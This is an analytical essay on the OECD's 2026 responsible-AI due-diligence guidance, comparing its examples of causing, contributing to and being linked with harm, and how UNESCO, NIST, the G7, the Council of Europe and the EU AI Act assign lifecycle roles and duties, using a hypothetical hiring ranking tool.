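The OECD's example of a company causing harm is Company V, which develops and deploys a model that generates text, audio and video. The company trains the model on public data and on private data that users provide when they subscribe or type in prompts. It doesn't effectively tell users about this, and it fails to stop the model from revealing private data in its outputs. The OECD finds that Company V causes the harm to privacy and should therefore stop the leaks and compensate or otherwise help the people affected. Responsibility is easy to assign here because one company does everything, and the OECD doesn't say what would change if another firm had built the app in which the data leaked.

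In the example of contribution, Company X sells a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails and the programs on their laptops, and flags behaviour such as fatigue or frequent criticism of the company. Company A, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without informed consent, uses the system in a warehouse. It then draws on the system's analysis when deciding to dismiss workers it believes are organising a union. Company A causes the harm, although it only uses the system. Company X contributes to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to do harm, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made harm more likely.

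In a variation, Company X gives an academic institution access to the same system for a study of productivity. The institution also monitors its employees without their informed consent. The OECD finds that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the intended use the institution reported was unlikely to cause harm and the institution was not a foreseeably high-risk customer.

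The difference in outcome is reasonable, but the OECD reaches it by changing what "intended use" means. In the warehouse case it means the use for which Company X designed the system, and in the academic case the use that the customer reported. The system and its missing safeguards are the same in both cases, so the outcome must depend on what Company X could have known about the customer. The word "foreseeably" should prevent a seller from benefiting by not asking, as should the OECD's advice to screen customers and flag risky sales. The OECD doesn't say whether Company X remains directly linked to the harm at the institution. It probably does, since the harm arises from its product through a business relationship. If so, Company X should use its leverage, for example by threatening to withdraw access.

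In the last scenario, Company Y is developing a system to detect a form of skin cancer. It buys a dataset from Company B, whose workers review and label thousands of images, some of them graphic. Many workers report harm to their mental health. Company B offers them no psychological support and has no system for engaging with them, and local law gives them little protection. Company B causes the harm, and Company Y is directly linked to it.

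But if Company Y keeps buying from Company B and takes no steps to reduce the risk, the OECD says its link to the harm "may evolve into a contribution" over time. This is probably because a company contributes if it facilitates or incentivises harm, and a buyer that knows about the working conditions but keeps placing orders rewards the supplier for leaving them as they are. Once Company Y contributes, it owes the workers a share of the remedy and must also press its supplier to change. The OECD does not say how long it takes for a link to become a contribution, or whether a single letter to Company B would count as a step, so a serious attempt to reduce the risk, with a deadline, would be much safer.

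Suppose the firm trained the ranking tool on the employer's past decisions without checking them for bias, and the tool now ranks women too low. The employer probably causes the discrimination by relying on the rankings, and the firm probably contributes to it by supplying a tool that makes it likely. Both should help to remedy it, perhaps by reassessing the rejected applicants. Neither finding would determine who is liable in court, because the OECD treats observance of its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises as separate from legal liability.

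### The missing list of risks

A company can only assess its involvement in harms it has thought of. OECD Watch, which campaigned for the Guidance for two years, is disappointed that the final text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". It wanted a list, with detailed examples, of harms to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society. It also criticises the OECD for not addressing governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI. OECD Watch still considers the Guidance useful because the six steps cover matters that many other laws and standards miss.

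The OECD says it chose a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen" because existing frameworks already describe many risks, understanding of them keeps changing, and each company should identify its own priorities. Given a list, companies might also check only the risks on it. But the OECD could have avoided both problems by calling the list incomplete and updating it, as it does with other examples in the Guidance. The Guidance already lists high-risk uses and mentions particular harms, such as data centres that use too much water where supplies are at risk. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* promised an online tool with use cases later in 2026, which would be a good place for a fuller list.

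The criticism about governments is only partly fair. The OECD names law enforcement and intelligence agencies among the types of user whose risks companies should consider. It also advises companies to avoid contributing to the use of AI against peaceful protest, and to consider leaving places where they can't respect human rights.

### What a complaint can achieve

Any individual or organisation that believes a company has ignored these standards can complain to a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and handles complaints that companies have breached them. They can complain in a country where the company is based or operates, about its conduct anywhere in the world. The rejected applicant can therefore complain without being an AI actor.

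The Contact Point can offer mediation or conciliation. It must issue a final statement at the end of the process and can add recommendations. The OECD mentions no power to fine a company, order it to withdraw a system or award compensation. Because the procedure is consensual, a company can decline to negotiate, and the applicant may receive only the statement.

A Contact Point might reject the applicant's complaint if the firm and the employer both operate in only one country. The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises do not precisely define a multinational, but the international nature of a company's structure or activities is one of the main factors in deciding whether it is one. The OECD still expects small firms to carry out due diligence, too.

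## How other governance texts use the phases and the actors

A National Contact Point can't fine a company or order it to change a system, so governments that want enforceable duties have to write their own rules. Five texts show how governments have treated the OECD's terms: UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021), the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the G7's Hiroshima Process texts (2023), the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) and the EU's AI Act (2024, amended in 2026).

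| Text | OECD phases? | "AI actors"? | Enforceable duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | No, a longer list of its own | Yes, including end-users | No |
| NIST | Yes, adapted from the 2022 version | Yes, in a wider sense than the OECD's | No |
| Hiroshima Process | No list | Yes, without a definition | No |
| Council of Europe | Nearly, in the explanatory report | No | On states that ratify, once in force |
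| EU AI Act | No | No | Yes, with fines |

### UNESCO and NIST include more people

UNESCO's AI lifecycle runs from research and design to disassembly and termination. It includes use, trade and financing, which are not phases in the OECD's lifecycle. UNESCO defines an AI actor as anyone "involved in at least one stage" and names end-users among its examples.

The recruiter who reads the ranked list and the investor who paid for the tool are therefore both AI actors. The rejected applicant is affected by the tool but probably isn't an AI actor, because the applicant takes no part in any stage. UNESCO also wants ethical responsibility and liability for decisions based on AI to rest with AI actors according to their role. This stops a company from blaming the machine, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the investor, the firm, the employer or the recruiter is responsible. The text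 isn't binding, so no court has to use it to decide.

NIST's framework is also voluntary. It quotes the OECD's definition of AI actors and credits its lifecycle diagram to the OECD's 2022 classification framework, with slight modifications. It replaces "economic context" with the more general "application context". In the OECD's diagram, verification and validation form one stage, next to model building, whereas NIST spreads testing, evaluation, verification and validation over the whole lifecycle. Under NIST's approach, testers of the ranking tool would start with the assumptions in the specification, such as whether past hiring decisions are a sensible measure of a good applicant. They would then test the model and the tool as installed at the employer, and track errors for as long as recruiters use it.

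An appendix to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists tasks by kind of actor. Besides designers, developers and operators, it covers people who buy AI systems, assess their impact or hold legal and managerial authority over them. NIST also considers it best practice to separate those who build a model from those who verify it, which gives independent testers a role that the OECD's 2022 framework did not include.

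NIST then departs from the definition it quotes. Its AI actors may include advocacy groups, end-users and "potentially impacted individuals and communities", so the rejected applicant counts as an AI actor. This causes few problems within the framework, where such groups only inform the people who manage the risks. But if a government copied NIST's usage into a rule that gives "AI actors" duties, the applicant would have those duties too.

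The OECD's 2026 Guidance still cites the 2023 edition. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not change the lifecycle diagram, but they could affect NIST's advice that AI actors work in diverse teams. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028.

### The Hiroshima Process and the Council of Europe

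In October 2023 the G7 governments published eleven guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, such as the most capable generative models. In December they published principles for "all AI actors", which apply the same eleven "when and as applicable" and add a twelfth on responsible use, which includes improving digital literacy and sharing information about risks.

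All three texts are therefore addressed to the developer of a leading language model, while the firm and the employer have to rely mainly on the December one. In that text, the G7 acknowledge that some elements can apply only to developers but don't mark which, so a firm that builds a product on someone else's model has to work this out for itself. The texts are voluntary and mention the lifecycle without listing its phases. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme in which companies describe how they apply the code.

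The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the EU, chose a treaty that covers "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty doesn't define the lifecycle. The explanatory report says the term is meant to cover everything from design to retirement, whoever does it, and gives examples inspired by the OECD's latest work. The examples follow the OECD's seven phases closely, except that they split "make available for use/deploy" into supply and then deployment.

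The convention does not need the term "AI actor" because its duties fall on states. A state must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private companies that act for them. It must also address the risks from other companies, but it may do so either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking other measures. If the employer in the example were a city council, the state would therefore have less choice than with a private employer. The convention itself places no duty on the firm in either case, so the firm would have to comply only with whatever national law the state passes.

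The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after opening, it did not yet have the required ratifications.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adopts the OECD's revised definition of an AI system almost word for word. The main change is that it merges the definition's two sentences into one. The Act takes little else from the OECD. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the "lifecycle" without defining that word, and it doesn't use "AI actor" as a legal category.

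The EU AI Act's general term for actors is "operator". In the text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the term covers only providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that orders a finished tool from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider, even if its staff did none of the engineering. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

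The EU AI Act ties most duties to legal events instead of phases. "Placing on the market" is the first supply of a system or general-purpose model in the EU. "Putting into service" is the supply of a system for first use, including the developer's own use. If the firm uses its system to rank applicants for its own vacancies before it has any customers, it is already both provider and deployer. The OECD left this case open. The Act excludes research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

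Software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The people and companies in the example would have these roles:

| Who | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Company that labels the data | Not an operator; possibly a supplier that needs a written agreement with the firm |
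| Firm that adapts the model and sells the tool | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
| Company that resells the tool | Distributor, or importer if it first brings in a non-EU firm's tool |
| Employer | Deployer |
| Recruiter | None, because the recruiter acts under the employer's authority |
| Investor | None through funding alone |
| Rejected applicant | Affected person |

The labelling company loses the most under the EU AI Act, which gives it no role of its own, although it is an AI actor under the OECD Recommendation. The applicant gains, because the Act gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain decisions are based on high-risk systems.

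### How a user becomes a provider

An employer doesn't necessarily remain a deployer. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out three ways in which a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
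- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third way is easy to overlook because it doesn't require writing any code. The employer might cancel its contract with the firm and use a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs instead. If the chatbot's developer never intended it for recruitment, the employer has arguably changed its purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

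The second way depends on what the original provider planned. A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If the firm described its weekly retraining in that assessment, the updates are not substantial. If the employer starts retraining the tool on its own initiative and the tool becomes less accurate or more biased, the changes may well be substantial. This test is more precise than the OECD's advice to review risks after "significant" changes, but it gives providers a reason to describe future updates as broadly as they can. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI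 Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

Once the employer becomes the provider, the firm stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains the provider of the copies it sold to others. The OECD instead treats a company that adapts a system as an additional AI actor. Under the OECD's involvement test, the firm could still have contributed to harm caused by the modified tool.

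The firm also keeps a duty to help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, where these are relevant. It also makes a breach of this duty punishable under the Act's middle tier of fines, which reaches €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

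The duty has an exception for a provider that has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The chatbot's developer could rule out recruitment in its terms and would then have no such duty to the employer. The firm couldn't use the exception, because its tool is high-risk from the start. Read literally, the exception excludes the entire paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. But the legislators can hardly have wanted a developer to remain responsible for a use it had forbidden, and the end of the exception mentions only cooperation and documentation.

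The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must also specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the provider needs. The firm therefore needs such an agreement with the language model's developer. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. A developer probably can't negotiate with each of the thousands of people who download its weights, so standard licence terms may have to suffice. The rule is still much firmer than the OECD's request that AI actors cooperate "as appropriate".

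The model itself has separate rules. The law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that, under the Commission's guidelines, not everyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A small firm that fine-tunes a large model on old job applications will fall far below that, so it is the provider of the ranking tool but not of the model inside it. Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that these smaller modifications comply. The model's documentation could then go out of date without anyone clearly having to correct it.

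### Which duties already apply

Most of the duties in the example do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. One of the missing standards, on quality management, was published in October 2026, and the rest are still in development, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

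The language model's developer has had duties since 2 August 2025, when the chapter on general-purpose models began to apply. The Act's bans on certain practices, most of which have applied since February 2025, also cover the firm and the employer. Both must support their staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 amendment removed the requirement to "ensure" a sufficient level of it.

A tool that is on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. According to an EU recital, one lawfully sold unit covers later units of the same type and model. The firm could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged tool without meeting the high-risk rules. It is uncertain whether weekly retraining changes the "design". If the employer is a public authority, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any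 case.

### Two meanings of "deploy"

The firm deploys the ranking tool in the OECD's sense by making it available for use, but in the EU's sense the deployer is the employer. The OECD acknowledges this conflict in note 6 of the 2026 Guidance and describes the EU's deployer as "more akin" to the Guidance's third group, the users.

The difference can change who is responsible for a task. If a contract says "the party deploying the system monitors it for bias", that party is the firm under the OECD's meaning and the employer under the EU's. The difference also affects how the Recommendation is read, because its definition of AI actors includes those who "deploy or operate AI". A reader who applies the EU's meaning would count every business that uses a chatbot as an AI actor and lose the OECD's distinction between actors and users. The OECD's note that rules out this reading is at the back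 of a different document.

"More akin" is suitably cautious, because the categories don't match exactly. The EU calls the employer a deployer whether it runs the tool itself or its recruiters only log in to it. Under the Recommendation, the employer is clearly an AI actor only if it runs the tool itself. The EU's term also includes public authorities and self-employed people, whereas the Guidance is about enterprises.

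The nearest EU expression to the OECD's "deploy" is "making available on the market", but this covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who puts a model online would deploy it in the OECD's sense without making it available on the market. The Council of Europe's text avoids the ambiguity by listing supply and deployment separately, and a contract could do the same.

### How much of this is the OECD's influence?

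The OECD states on its website that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system "and lifecycle" in their laws and guidance. The OECD has an interest in presenting its influence as broad, so evidence from those governments and organisations is stronger.

There is good evidence that the Act's definition of "AI system" draws on the OECD's. On 26 January 2024 the Presidency of the Council of the European Union, which had negotiated the Act for the member states, sent their representatives an *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). It explains that the negotiators changed the definition to bring it closer to the work of international organisations, "notably the OECD". The text of the law on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page mentions only "international organisations working on AI", but the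 shared wording leaves little doubt that this means the OECD. This fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that most regulatory definitions of AI systems go back to the OECD.

The OECD's statement is too broad when applied to the lifecycle. NIST and the Council of Europe's drafters credit the OECD, but the EU has no list of phases, and UNESCO, a UN agency, has a different one. The OECD was more careful in its 2024 report to its Council, where it said only that the EU and the Council of Europe had adopted its definition of an AI system.

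Similar wording also doesn't show who borrowed from whom. NIST's 2023 framework already included the testing and evaluation that the OECD added to its lifecycle in 2024, and the OECD named NIST's simpler list as one reason for the revision. The phrase "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely" in the 2026 Guidance was also already in NIST's framework. The OECD and NIST want their rules to be compatible, and they have evidently borrowed from each other.

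The evidence is weakest for "AI actors". In the same 2024 report, the OECD writes that its definitions of actors and stakeholders have served as the basis for others "at national and regional levels", but it names none there. NIST clearly based its definition on the OECD's, though it broadened the term. UNESCO uses the term for a larger group, and the two texts with binding duties don't use it. The EU probably had a practical reason. To fine a company, an authority has to prove that the rule covers it, and it is easier to prove who sold a system, or whose name is on it, than whose role was "active".
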